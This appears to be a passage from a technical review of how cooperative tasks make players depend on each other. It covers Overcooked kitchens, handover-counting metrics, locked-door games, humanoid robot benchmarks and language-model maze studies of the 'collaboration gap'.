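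Having different towers encouraged people to take part, though only solo tests could show whether a team needed every player. Teams could finish the first level with 14,000 units of gold unspent, and they found many different ways to win. Only about 4% of the messages Haduong classified involved negotiating. She attributes this to the generous budget, which let players explore ideas without having to agree on a single best plan.

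The scoring rewarded teams for saving money, and three attempts at each level gave them a chance to learn how, but their spending changed little between attempts. They could already win comfortably, so they may have seen little reason to risk a cheaper plan. A tighter budget would probably have led to more negotiation, but also to more lost games.

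## Splitting the workspace: kitchens, doors and handovers

Walls and locked doors can make two players depend on each other even if both have the same controls and abilities. A wall does this when each side lacks something the task needs, so neither player can finish alone, and objects can still cross, so the two can finish together. Designers usually use a barrier that lets objects through but not players, such as a counter that both can reach. The players' situation resembles a planning problem in which each truck must stay in its own city.

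A locked door makes one player's movement depend on the other's actions, and the type of lock determines how closely the two must work together. If a switch opens the door permanently, one player can flip it and leave, and the other can go through later. If the door stays open only while someone stands on a button, one player has to stay there while the other goes through.

### The Overcooked kitchens

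The best-known tasks of this kind come from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. The kitchen is a grid. At each step, a cook can move one square in any of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The recipe is always the same:

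1. Put three onions in a pot.
2. Wait 20 steps for the soup to cook.
3. Fetch a dish and use it to take the soup out of the pot.
4. Carry the soup to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points.

Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes, but a cook can carry only one thing at a time.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. In some, such as Cramped Room, the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two cooks, so they can't collide. One cook can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving counter. Each soup requires at least four handovers, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter.

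Counter Circuit is a ring-shaped corridor around a long central counter. Either cook can make soup alone, but passing an onion across the counter saves carrying it around the ring.

Carroll and colleagues also give a rough idea of how well a lone cook does. They recorded pairs of people playing for about 1,200 steps and discarded games that fell below roughly what one person could score alone. In Counter Circuit, the cut-off was 180 points, or nine soups. They list a cut-off of 160 for Forced Coordination too, but this cannot be a solo score because a lone cook there cannot deliver any soup.

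Researchers still use all five kitchens. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes Forced Coordination as especially sensitive to the players' roles and handover conventions. This sensitivity may depend more on how the agents were trained than on the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues trained agents from more varied starting situations and nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in Forced Coordination.

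The wall makes players wait, because the cook at the pots can do little until the first onions arrive. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, includes a variant called Bothway Coordination that puts onions and pots on both sides. This reduces the waiting and gives the cooks more ways to divide the work, but onions no longer have to cross. A designer who makes this change should run the solo baselines again.

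The wall also prevents an agent from making up for a weak partner. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) introduces Albatross, an agent that estimates how rational its partner is and relies more on itself when the estimate is low. With a partner trained to imitate people, Albatross outscored six other methods in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. The researchers note that rewards there depend heavily on the other player's actions. An agent at the pots cannot fetch onions itself, so it depends on its partner to pass them.

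### Counting useful handovers

The score in Counter Circuit does not show whether the cooks passed anything to each other. In the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, Biswas and colleagues proposed a measure that does, called constructive interdependence. It counts the cases where one player's action enables the other's and the result contributes to the goal.

The method first translates a recorded game into STRIPS, a language from automated planning. A list of true facts, such as "the counter is empty", describes each moment of the game. Three sets of facts describe each action a:

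- pre(a), the preconditions, which must be true before the action
- add(a), the facts that the action makes true
- del(a), the facts that the action makes false

The count then takes four steps.

1. **Find a link between two actions.** Player j acts at time t₀ and player i acts k steps later. The actions are interdependent if add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ), which means that what the first action made true is something the second action needed. Player j is the giver, player i is the receiver, and the link is associated with an object.
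2. **Check that the link is goal-reaching.** Follow the object to the end of the game. Its final state must be part of the goal.
3. **Check that the link is non-looping.** The giver must not get the object back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have had it in that state before.
4. **Count the links that pass both checks.** The total is the team's constructive interdependence for that round.

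Suppose Ada puts an onion on the central counter in Counter Circuit, and Ben picks it up ten steps later. Ada's action requires the fact "counter empty", which it deletes, and adds the fact "onion on counter". Ben's action has "onion on counter" as a precondition, so the two actions are linked, with Ada as the giver and Ben as the receiver.

Ben puts the onion in a pot, and one of them later serves the soup. The link is goal-reaching because the onion ended up in a delivered soup. The link is also non-looping, because Ada never got the onion back and Ben had not held it before. The count therefore goes up by one. It would have stayed at zero if time had run out before anyone served the soup, or if Ben had put the onion back and Ada had picked it up again.

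The measure does not account for intentions. If Ada put the onion down only to free her hands, and Ben happened to need one, the handover would still count. The measure also leaves out help without such a link. A cook who steps aside in a narrow corridor gets no credit unless the researcher has included a fact for whether the corridor is clear.

The rule against loops can also exclude useful help. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a nurse who briefly hands a medical kit to a colleague, takes it back, and treats a victim with it. They suggest adding a label to the kit's state to show that the handover was temporary. The count therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes the game.

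### How agents respond to an onion on the counter

Biswas and colleagues used the measure to test four agents built for zero-shot cooperation. The developers of all four first created a varied group of partners through self-play, then trained the final agent with partners from that group. The methods differ mainly in where the variety comes from:

- **FCP** (fictitious co-play) includes earlier, less skilled versions of the partners.
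- **MEP** (maximum entropy population-based training) rewards the group for behaving in varied ways.
- **HSP** (hidden-utility self-play) gives some partners private preferences, such as a liking for handling certain items. It comes from Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*.
- **COLE**, from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), takes account of which agents fail to cooperate with one another.

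Each agent played with a copy of itself, a scripted partner, a "proxy" trained to imitate people, and real people. The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Most had never played Overcooked. Each participant played 16 rounds.

The scripted partner played only in Counter Circuit, where it kept putting onions on the central counter for the agent to cook. If the agents had cooperated, COLE's team would have averaged about 4.4 constructive handovers per game and MEP's about 6.6, but they averaged 0.60 and 0.83. (The paper's text gives 1.83 for MEP, but its results table gives 0.83.) COLE's 36 points equal 1.8 soups, or 5.4 onions, so it must have fetched nearly all of its onions itself. HSP and FCP ignored every onion their partner offered and scored nothing.

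HSP's zero is surprising because Yu and colleagues had tested it in the same kitchen with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on counters. HSP's team averaged 107.5 points there, and FCP's averaged 63.7. The scripts may have put the onions in different places, and the two groups may have used different training runs or game lengths. Until someone tests the same agents with both scripts, the zeros are weak evidence about the training methods.

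When the agents played with copies of themselves, some worked very differently but got similar scores. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP each scored 120, but COLE made 10.23 constructive handovers and HSP made 1.82. With the human proxy, MEP scored 140 with only 1.05 constructive handovers.

The next table gives the averages for teams that included a person. The "ignored" columns show how often the agent failed to act on a human move that could have started a handover, such as leaving an onion on the counter.

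| Agent | Points, Counter Circuit | Constructive handovers | Ignored | Points, Forced Coordination | Constructive handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.87 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.10 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.55 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.34 | 7.06 | 37% |

A team's reward correlated strongly with its constructive interdependence where cooperation was required (r = 0.81), but only weakly where it was optional (r = 0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation in Forced Coordination but not in Counter Circuit.

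The agents ignored between 70% and 98% of the human moves in Counter Circuit. This probably overstates how often they turned down help, because people also put onions down for other reasons, and some participants preferred to work alone. HSP looks better in Yu and colleagues' own study with people, where it passed onions across the counter more often than the FCP and MEP agents. In Biswas and colleagues' study, HSP also made more constructive handovers than FCP and MEP, but it still ignored most of the human moves.

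Participants rated the agents more favorably than these figures would suggest. In Counter Circuit, they were asked whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and their average agreement was 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3. The questionnaire alone would not have shown how seldom the agents picked up what people left for them.

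### Handovers that the counter makes unavoidable

There is a simpler explanation for the strong correlation in Forced Coordination. Every soup there needs four handovers and earns 20 points, so a team that makes only the necessary handovers will have a count equal to its reward divided by five. The human teams' averages fit this almost perfectly:

| Agent | Reward ÷ 5 | Measured handovers |
|---|---|---|
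| COLE | 11.37 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 8.82 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 12.11 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 7.07 | 7.06 |

In this kitchen, the measure is nearly the score in different units, because the layout forces people to pass ingredients across the counter to make soup. The correlation is therefore little evidence of whether one team cooperates better than another that serves the same number of soups.

The correlation is 0.81. It would be close to 1 if the count always followed this rule, so individual rounds must have departed from it more than the averages do. Some departures suggest problems with the count. In self-play, COLE averaged 200 points in Forced Coordination, or ten soups. That should have taken at least 40 handovers, but the reported average is 30.43. Either the software missed some handovers or the two averages came from different sets of games.

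The weak correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative because nothing in the layout ties the two numbers together, but passing onions may still help. Average counts ranged only from 0.92 to 1.89, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity varies so little.

The layout also affects how often agents ignore people. An agent at the pots in Forced Coordination can get onions only from the counter, so it has a stronger reason to take one from there than an agent that can walk to a dispenser. Agents ignored people less often in this layout (37% to 41%), but that doesn't necessarily mean they understood their partners better.

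One remedy is to subtract the unavoidable handovers and report only the extra ones. In Forced Coordination, this would leave almost nothing to report, so researchers would need other measures of how well the cooks work together, such as how long each onion sits on the counter or how often the cook at the pots waits for one.

### Paying agents to cooperate

Biswas and colleagues also tried adding the measure to the reward that agents receive in training:

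r_modified = r_task + α × r_teaming

Here r_task is the usual reward for soups, r_teaming is the team's constructive interdependence, and α is a weight, set to 0.3. FCP, MEP and HSP agents trained for 5 million steps with and without the extra term. Constructive interdependence hardly changed during training without the term but rose steadily with it, while task reward stayed about the same.

If a soup earns the usual 20 points, passing all three onions across the counter in Counter Circuit earns a bonus of only 0.9. This is too small to justify losing a soup for the sake of extra handovers, but it may be enough to favour passing onions across the counter when carrying them around it works about equally well. The rule against loops stops agents from earning the bonus by passing the same onion back and forth. In Forced Coordination, four handovers would raise the value of each soup from 20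 to 21.2, so the bonus would do little to change what the agents learn.

The experiment is preliminary. An agent that uses the counter more in training may still fail to recognise when a person wants to use it, and Biswas and colleagues have not reported how people fared with the retrained agents.

### Two treasures behind locked doors

Doors can make each player depend on the other during a single game. In *Co-GAIL*, Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021) adapted a minigame from Super Mario Party in which two players each have to fetch a treasure and take it to an exit. The treasures are in locked rooms in two corners of the map. A player can enter a room only if the other presses a button beside it. Once one player has a treasure, the two swap jobs so that the other can get one too.

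There are four ways to do this, depending on who gets a treasure first and which side of the map each player takes. Each works only if both players follow it. If both go to buttons and wait, nobody fetches a treasure. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on 60 recorded games between two people, and it learned to estimate the human's strategy from their recent movements.

Four people then played 20 games each with the agent and won 100%, 90%, 85% and 80% of them. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give this range as 85% to 100%. They also report their own later pilot study of the same agent, in which it completed the game with only 25% of participants in one of the four strategies.

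Pandya and colleagues suggest that the original users had become familiar with how to play with this agent. Each user played 80 games, 20 with this agent and 20 with each of three others. The original study also contains evidence for this explanation. When the agent played alongside recordings of people, which could not react to it, it succeeded only 53% of the time. The agent that did worst with recordings succeeded 21% of the time, but it won an average of 62.5% of its games with the four live users. People evidently made up for much of what the agents got wrong, though they could do this partly by waiting for a slow agent, without learning its habits.

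The two results are not directly comparable, because the 25% is for a single strategy, while the original users could settle on whichever strategy worked. But newcomers do not know which strategies an agent handles badly, so an experiment meant to predict how an agent will do with new people should report each person's first game separately and give a success rate for each strategy.

For their main study, Pandya and colleagues replaced the agent with a planner that inferred the person's strategy from their first movements. Before play, the robot also explained possible strategies using short descriptions and images or video of key moments. People who received these explanations explored more of the strategies and worked more efficiently with a new robot partner. Some of the difficulty in a game like this comes from not knowing the possible strategies, and a short explanation can fix that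 without changing the doors.

### Scoring the shared parts of a task separately

Even a task that requires two players usually includes stretches when each works alone, and a low overall score may come from those stretches rather than from poor cooperation. *CoHuB* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each task into three phases and scores them separately. The benchmark has ten tasks for simulated humanoid robots, eight for two robots and two for three. Learned policies control the robots. The training examples came from people who each controlled one robot through a virtual-reality headset.

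A phase is collaborative if completing it requires the robots to interact. In the FrameHang task, two robots pick up a large picture frame and hang it on a peg. Gripping each side of the frame is non-collaborative, while lifting it together and guiding it onto the peg are collaborative.

Failures add up over a task. If a pair has a 70% chance of completing each of three phases, it reaches the last phase only about half the time and completes all three about 34% of the time. To compare the phases more fairly, Park and colleagues start each test at the beginning of the phase being tested, using situations taken from 50 human demonstrations.

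Every kind of policy that Park and colleagues tested did worse in collaborative phases. Fast-WAM, a model that also learns to predict video, completed 76.8% of non-collaborative phases and 62.7% of collaborative ones. π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, completed 76.6% and 52.4%. The two would have looked equally good if judged only on the non-collaborative phases. The researchers caution that the collaborative phases may also be harder. Holding a swinging frame level is difficult whoever holds the other end, so a stronger test would give one policy control of both robots and measure how much of the gap between phases remained.

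Separate scores also help to explain failures. In the Handover task, one robot passes a bottle to another, which places it on a target. Both models completed this task only 2% of the time. π0.5 often failed to work with its partner, hitting the partner's arm during the transfer. Fast-WAM more often completed the transfer but then failed to let go of the bottle at the target, an error that did not involve its partner.

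In Handover, the robots depend on each other because of the scoring rules as well as the room. The bottle has to pass from one robot's right hand to the other's, so a robot that walked over and placed it on the target alone would get no credit. Success shows that the robots can hand over a bottle, but not that the job needed two robots.

The phase labels can miss dependence too. In CartService, one robot pushes a trolley to a table, and the other moves a bottle from the trolley to the table. Park and colleagues classify all three phases as non-collaborative, although the second robot cannot start until the first has delivered the trolley. Biswas and colleagues' measure could count this link, because parking the trolley satisfies a precondition for lifting the bottle. The measure would be harder to apply to two robots carrying a table, because both have to hold on at the same time and neither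 action comes first.

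## Splitting information between players who must talk

A designer can make two players depend on each other by hiding different facts from each, even if both can make any move. This suits players who communicate in language, such as two people in separate rooms or two language models. If each holds half of the information the task needs, they have to exchange it in messages. The receiver can misunderstand a message even when it arrives intact, a problem that doesn't arise when players pass an object, such as an onion left on a counter.

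### Two people and a maze

Psychologists built such tasks long before language models existed. In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) had pairs of Glasgow students play a computer game from separate rooms while talking to each other. Each player moved a marker through a maze of small boxes joined by paths, and both markers had to reach their goals. Neither player could see the other's marker or goal.

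Gates blocked some of the paths, and the gates gave the players a reason to talk. Each screen marked certain boxes as switches, but only the partner could use them. If Ada stepped on a box that Ben's screen marked as a switch, all of Ben's closed paths opened and all his open ones closed. When Ben was stuck, he had to find out where Ada was and direct her to a switch that she could not see. (Ada might also land on one by accident, so a random-partner baseline would be as useful here as on the tray.)

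Garrod and Anderson recorded 29 pairs playing 56 games and collected 1,396 descriptions of places in the maze. About 37% of these described a route, such as two along and two up from the bottom right corner. Another 23% used coordinates, such as "C 4". The meaning of ordinary words varied between pairs. Some used "row" only for vertical lines of boxes, and others used it only for horizontal ones.

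Within a pair, though, descriptions were very consistent. If one player said "third row two along", the other would typically reply in the same form. Garrod and Anderson compare the players' problem to a phone call that gets cut off, where the call resumes only if one person calls back and the other waits. English has no rule for what "row" means in a maze of boxes, so each pair had to settle on its own, which is the same kind of problem as in the door game described earlier.

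### Grounding

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process by which people establish that they have understood each other "grounding". Grounding succeeds, in their account, when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their present purposes. In the maze game, this includes understanding terms the same way, such as whether a row runs across or down.

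On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two parts. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a caller reads out part of a book's number, "F six two", and the other person repeats it. The caller says yes, and the other person ends the exchange by thanking them.

Listeners commonly give evidence of understanding by acknowledging ("uh huh"), making a relevant next move in the conversation, or visibly paying attention. Two language models that exchange text can use only the first two. An acknowledgment such as "I agree" is weak evidence, since a player who has misunderstood can write it just as easily.

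People don't ground everything carefully. Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to minimise their combined effort, and a rough description that the listener can query often takes less work than a perfect one. This depends on someone noticing when the description fails. *The Challenge of Dialogue* reproduces an exchange from the maze game in which the players misunderstand each other about one player's location for the first seven lines. A worried question in the eighth line reveals the confusion, and by the twelfth they agree on the location and how to describe it.

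### The same problem for language models

*The Collaboration Gap* adapts the maze for pairs of language models. In the main experiments, the maze is a 6 × 6 grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route takes seven to nine steps on average. The two models control a single marker and must agree on each move. They can talk for up to 50 turns in any format.

The experimenters tested 32 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model made 100 attempts in each of the three conditions: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and talking to a copy of itself, with each given one half-map.

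Because the format is free, another language model reads each conversation and extracts the agreed route. A program then checks the route under every common way of numbering the cells: counting from 0 or 1, starting from any of the four corners, and giving the row or the column first. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 readings, so a pair does not lose points for an unusual but consistent system. The score is

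(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair stops two steps short, it scores 0.75. A pair that wanders until it is ten steps away scores −0.25.

### When rows and columns change places

A small invented maze shows how two players can read their maps correctly and still fail. S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall, a dot is an open cell and a question mark is a hidden cell.

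| | Full maze | Ada's map | Ben's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | S . . | S . ? | S ? . |
| Row 2 | # # . | ? # ? | # ? . |
| Row 3 | . . G | . ? G | ? . G |

The only route runs along the top and down the right side. Ada gives the row first and Ben the column first, but neither mentions this. They agree that the start is at (1,1) and the goal is at (3,3), because those cells have the same coordinates in both systems.

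Ada reports that (1,2) is open, meaning the cell to the right of the start. Ben looks at column 1, row 2, the cell below the start, and sees a wall. He tells her she is wrong. Both have read their maps correctly, but each seems to the other to have made a mistake.

That argument may lead them to find the problem. A misreading that happens to match Ada's map is worse. Suppose Ben reports that (3,1) is open, meaning the top right cell, but Ada reads it as row 3, column 1, in the bottom left. Her map shows that cell as open too, so she has no reason to ask what he meant. She believes Ben has confirmed something she already knew, and she still doesn't know whether the top right cell is open.

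The same clash occurred between two copies of Grok 3 in *The Collaboration Gap*, where the start and goal also had symmetrical coordinates. A designer can make the clash easier or harder to notice by moving the goal. If the goal were in row 2, column 3, Ada would call it (2,3) and Ben (3,2), so they would probably discover the difference in their first messages.

### How much the models lost

Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone, some by far more than others. The table gives results for seven of these pairs, with the average score in the second column and the share of mazes completed in the third.

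| Model | Average score | Mazes completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini's pairs almost never reached the goal, even though their average score of 0.39 suggests modest success. The average score is useful for comparing weak models, but the completion rate better shows whether a pair can do the job.

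The scoring caused a few of the failures. Some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 decided to split up and explore separately, which the instructions did not clearly forbid, and the program marked these games as lost. GPT-5's few failures happened because the program did not recognise its notation, in which "r1c2" means row 1, column 2.

To find out what successful pairs did differently, the researchers had language models label a sample of conversations from 53 pairings, including mixed ones. Each conversation received a grounding score based on whether the players agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps, and merged them early. Pairings with higher grounding scores solved more of the maze (r = 0.69). Players who planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for those who worked out their route as they went, but planning ahead didn't help without grounding. Stronger models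 tend to do all of these things, so the analysis adjusts for model strength, but it uses three rough strength categories that the researchers assigned themselves.

### Who speaks first

Mixed pairs in the maze often did better when the stronger model spoke first. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 and completed 52% of mazes when o3 spoke first, compared with 0.62 and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did.

The opening messages suggest why. In the paper's example, o3 states its coordinate system, gives its half of the map, asks for the missing cells and proposes a first move. GPT-4.1 mini explains what the symbols mean but doesn't specify how to name cells. The second speaker tends to copy the first speaker's style, and o3 became less careful when GPT-4.1 mini spoke first.

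This led the experimenters to try a method they call relay inference. They let o3 begin a conversation with a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. A single opening message from o3 raised the scores of both weak models tested, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it could not have given away the solution. When two weak copies started the conversation and o3 joined later, it helped less the longer they had been talking.

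The experimenters think bringing in o3 late failed because it imitated the weak models' habits. A simpler reason may also be that some pairs had already agreed to walk into a wall, and a pair that does this has lost however good the replacement is.

The relay result also bears on adaptation value, the gain from fitting one's behaviour to a particular partner. An opening message that defines its own terms should work with almost anyone, just as the odd-or-even rule worked with every Alice in the bulb game. A player who always opens this way has less need to learn a partner's habits, so split information, though it forces the players to talk, may not force them to adapt to each other.

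### Four rules for splitting a task

A single maze cannot show whether the loss is peculiar to mazes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, therefore built 32 tasks and ran them on 11 models. Their "tax" is the collaboration gap under another name:

tax = s_full − s_pair

Here s_full is a model's average score when it works alone with all the information, and s_pair is the average score of two copies of the model that each have half of it. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 in pairs, a tax of 0.062. The tax is also divided by the solo score to give the share of its performance that a model loses by working in a pair.

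They require four things of each task, three of which they take from *The Collaboration Gap*.

**The task should be easy for one player with full information.** If it isn't, the gap between solo and paired performance reflects poor problem-solving as well as poor teamwork. A gap near zero might mean only that the model fails both alone and in pairs.

**Neither player's half of the information should be enough to solve the task.** If one player has all the information, it can ignore its partner, and the gap will be zero however badly the two communicate. The small maze above breaks this rule. Ben can see a wall below the start, so the first move must be to the right, and he can see that the top right corner and the cell below it are open. If he knows that a route exists, he can work it out without Ada. He would still have to talk to her to agree on moves, but he would not need her information.

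**A program can check the answer.** Sun and colleagues worry that an inconsistent grader adds noise to both scores. Random noise would mostly average out over enough games, so a consistent bias, such as grading long conversations more harshly, seems a greater danger.

**Players can express the content in several ways.** If there were only one way to write down a map, one player could send its half and the other could add it to its own without first agreeing on terms. The gap would then be close to zero, and researchers would learn little from it about grounding. But this rule also makes the size of the gap depend partly on how much ambiguity the designer builds in. The average gap of 28% across these tasks therefore describes this set of puzzles, not teamwork in general.

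### Which tasks suffer most

The tasks fall into three families: spatial tasks, which are mostly mazes and routes; relational tasks, which are questions about networks such as family trees; and constraint tasks, which include schedules, seating plans and logic puzzles. Five of the 11 models come from OpenAI: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other six are Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The table shows the average scores of all 11.

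| Family | One model, full information | One model, both halves | Two copies, half each | Share lost in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

(The last column averages each model's percentage loss, so it differs slightly from what the other columns imply.)

A lone model lost little performance when it had to combine the halves. Between 80% and 86% of the loss came from dividing the work between two copies, so it is fair to attribute most of the gap to the conversation. All 11 models lost most on spatial tasks and least on constraint tasks. The spatial tasks were also the hardest to solve alone (0.748). They barely meet the first rule, and some of their larger gap may reflect that difficulty.

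The weakest models lost about half their solo performance, and the strongest lost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro even did better in pairs on constraint tasks, perhaps because two copies get more chances to check an answer than one model with a single round of review.

Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano with each of three stronger models, and none of the pairs did clearly better when the stronger model spoke first. With GPT-5, the pair scored 0.71 when GPT-5 opened and 0.76 when GPT-4.1 nano did. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the order made almost no difference. These are averages over all 32 tasks, so a strong opening may still help in mazes, where one message can settle how to name the cells. But the results don't support having the stronger player speak first in every task.

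### Four ways a conversation fails

Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations, sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and grouped the themes into four stages. They call the first stage "grounding", a term they use more narrowly than Clark and Brennan do. They count a claim as grounded if it can be traced to something one of the players was given or told.

1. **Grounding.** In one street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls that did not exist. It had swapped the rows and columns of its own map. Its partner corrected a coordinate but never questioned the walls, and they ended up in the agreed route.
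2. **Querying.** Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle for seven turns, and neither asked the other for a specific fact. They got one of the 12 answers right.
3. **Integration.** Two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed on the first step of a maze and then declared the game finished. They never wrote down a combined map.
4. **Re-derivation.** In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote out a combined map with a wall in a certain cell, then proposed a route through that cell. It declared the game over in the same message, before its partner could check.

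Two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong in at least two of these ways, and about 13% failed without going wrong in any of them.

Changing the models' instructions gives better evidence that these failures cause losses. Sun and colleagues told the models to cite the source of every claim, ask their partner a specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have their partner rework the answer before finishing. Together, the four instructions closed about 38% of the gap, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Pairs needed slightly fewer turns but wrote longer messages.

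Leaving out one instruction at a time showed that the instruction to rework the answer mattered most. Without it, the other three closed only 10% of the gap. Removing the instruction about combining facts still left 36% of the gap closed, which is surprising because failure to combine facts had been the best single predictor of the gap. That failure may mostly be a sign of a conversation that is already going badly. The margins of error are wide, though, and a separate comparison in the same paper found a smaller benefit from the four instructions, with the average score rising from 0.402 to 0.439.

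### Sending probabilities instead of explanations

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, ask whether players would do better with much shorter messages. In their version of the 6 × 6 maze, two players take turns sending either their preferred move or a probability for each of the four moves. After four messages, the marker makes the last sender's preferred move, and a single wrong move loses the game.

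The advantage of probabilities is easiest to see in a guessing game that they analyse mathematically. The answer is 1 or 0, and the chance that it is 1 is

p = 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

where each b is a hidden fact equal to +1 or −1. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. Suppose b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. Then p = 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so 0 is the better guess.

| Round | Speaker | If they send probabilities | If they send only their guess |
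|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | 1 |

Bob infers from Alice's 0.70 that b₁ is +1. He combines this with his own fact and sends 0.55, from which Alice infers that b₂ is −1, and she reaches the right answer. If they send only guesses, Bob guesses 1 whichever value b₂ has, because his probability is either 0.85 or 0.55. Alice learns nothing from him and keeps her first guess. With these numbers, players who exchange only guesses choose the worse answer a quarter of the time.

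This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that moves a player rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Language models are often poorly calibrated. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. Stating probabilities instead of naming a move helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly and did not help the other three.

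They then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on. It also used the partner's previous message, since a model may drift towards what its partner has just said. After four messages, every model succeeded at least twice as often with the corrected probabilities as with the uncorrected ones.

Some of this gain has little to do with collaboration. The start was always in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A simple rule that overruled any preference for up or left helped GPT-5.4 nano about as much as the trained program did. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule. A designer could remove this shortcut by placing the start and goal at random.

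Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano send their full responses, and both models completed almost no mazes. The researchers conclude that more information doesn't always improve collaboration. But GPT-4.1 mini also completed only 1% of mazes through free conversation in *The Collaboration Gap*, where GPT-5 completed 97%. Short numerical messages may help models that communicate poorly, such as GPT-4.1 mini, but limit ones like GPT-5.

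The newest models in these three studies include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. Developers have since released stronger models, and GPT-4.1 mini's low scores are a poor guide to how those would perform. GPT-5 already lost little on 6 × 6 mazes and hardly anything on 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 ones, so testing a stronger model will probably require a larger maze or a different task.

### Replacing one model with a person

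All three studies paired AI agents with each other. A person working with an agent has the same basic problem, since each knows things the other doesn't and neither can be sure what the other's words mean. Office workers would recognise the four kinds of failure. But there are several reasons to expect different results when one partner is a person.

Models may behave differently towards people than towards other models. *The Collaboration Gap* told each model that its messages would go to another agent, because models trained as assistants can be too agreeable with users. An agent that would challenge another model's mistake about a wall might accept the same mistake from a person, which would widen the gap.

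Copies of one model also tend to share habits. In *The Collaboration Gap*, the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between identical models than between different ones. A person and an agent are more like two different models, and they probably differ more than any pair in these studies. But people are used to repairing misunderstandings. Garrod and Anderson's students coped with ambiguous words such as "row", while many models failed with plain coordinates.

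The remedies may not carry over either. With Sun and colleagues' four instructions, conversations averaged about 11,000 characters, or about 1,900 words. A model can read that in seconds, but a person would need about eight minutes, and typing half of it would take much longer. If people try to keep their joint effort low, as Clark and Brennan argue, most will not cite a source for every claim or retrace the whole route before agreeing. It may be more realistic for the agent to do this work, for example by writing out the combined map and asking the person to check one doubtful cell.

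A study with people would also need a different baseline. For two different players, Sun and colleagues define the tax using the better solo score. If a person scores 0.90 alone with the full map, an agent scores 0.98, and together they score 0.80, the gap is 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18. The experimenter must therefore test both players alone, using different mazes so the person cannot remember the answers.

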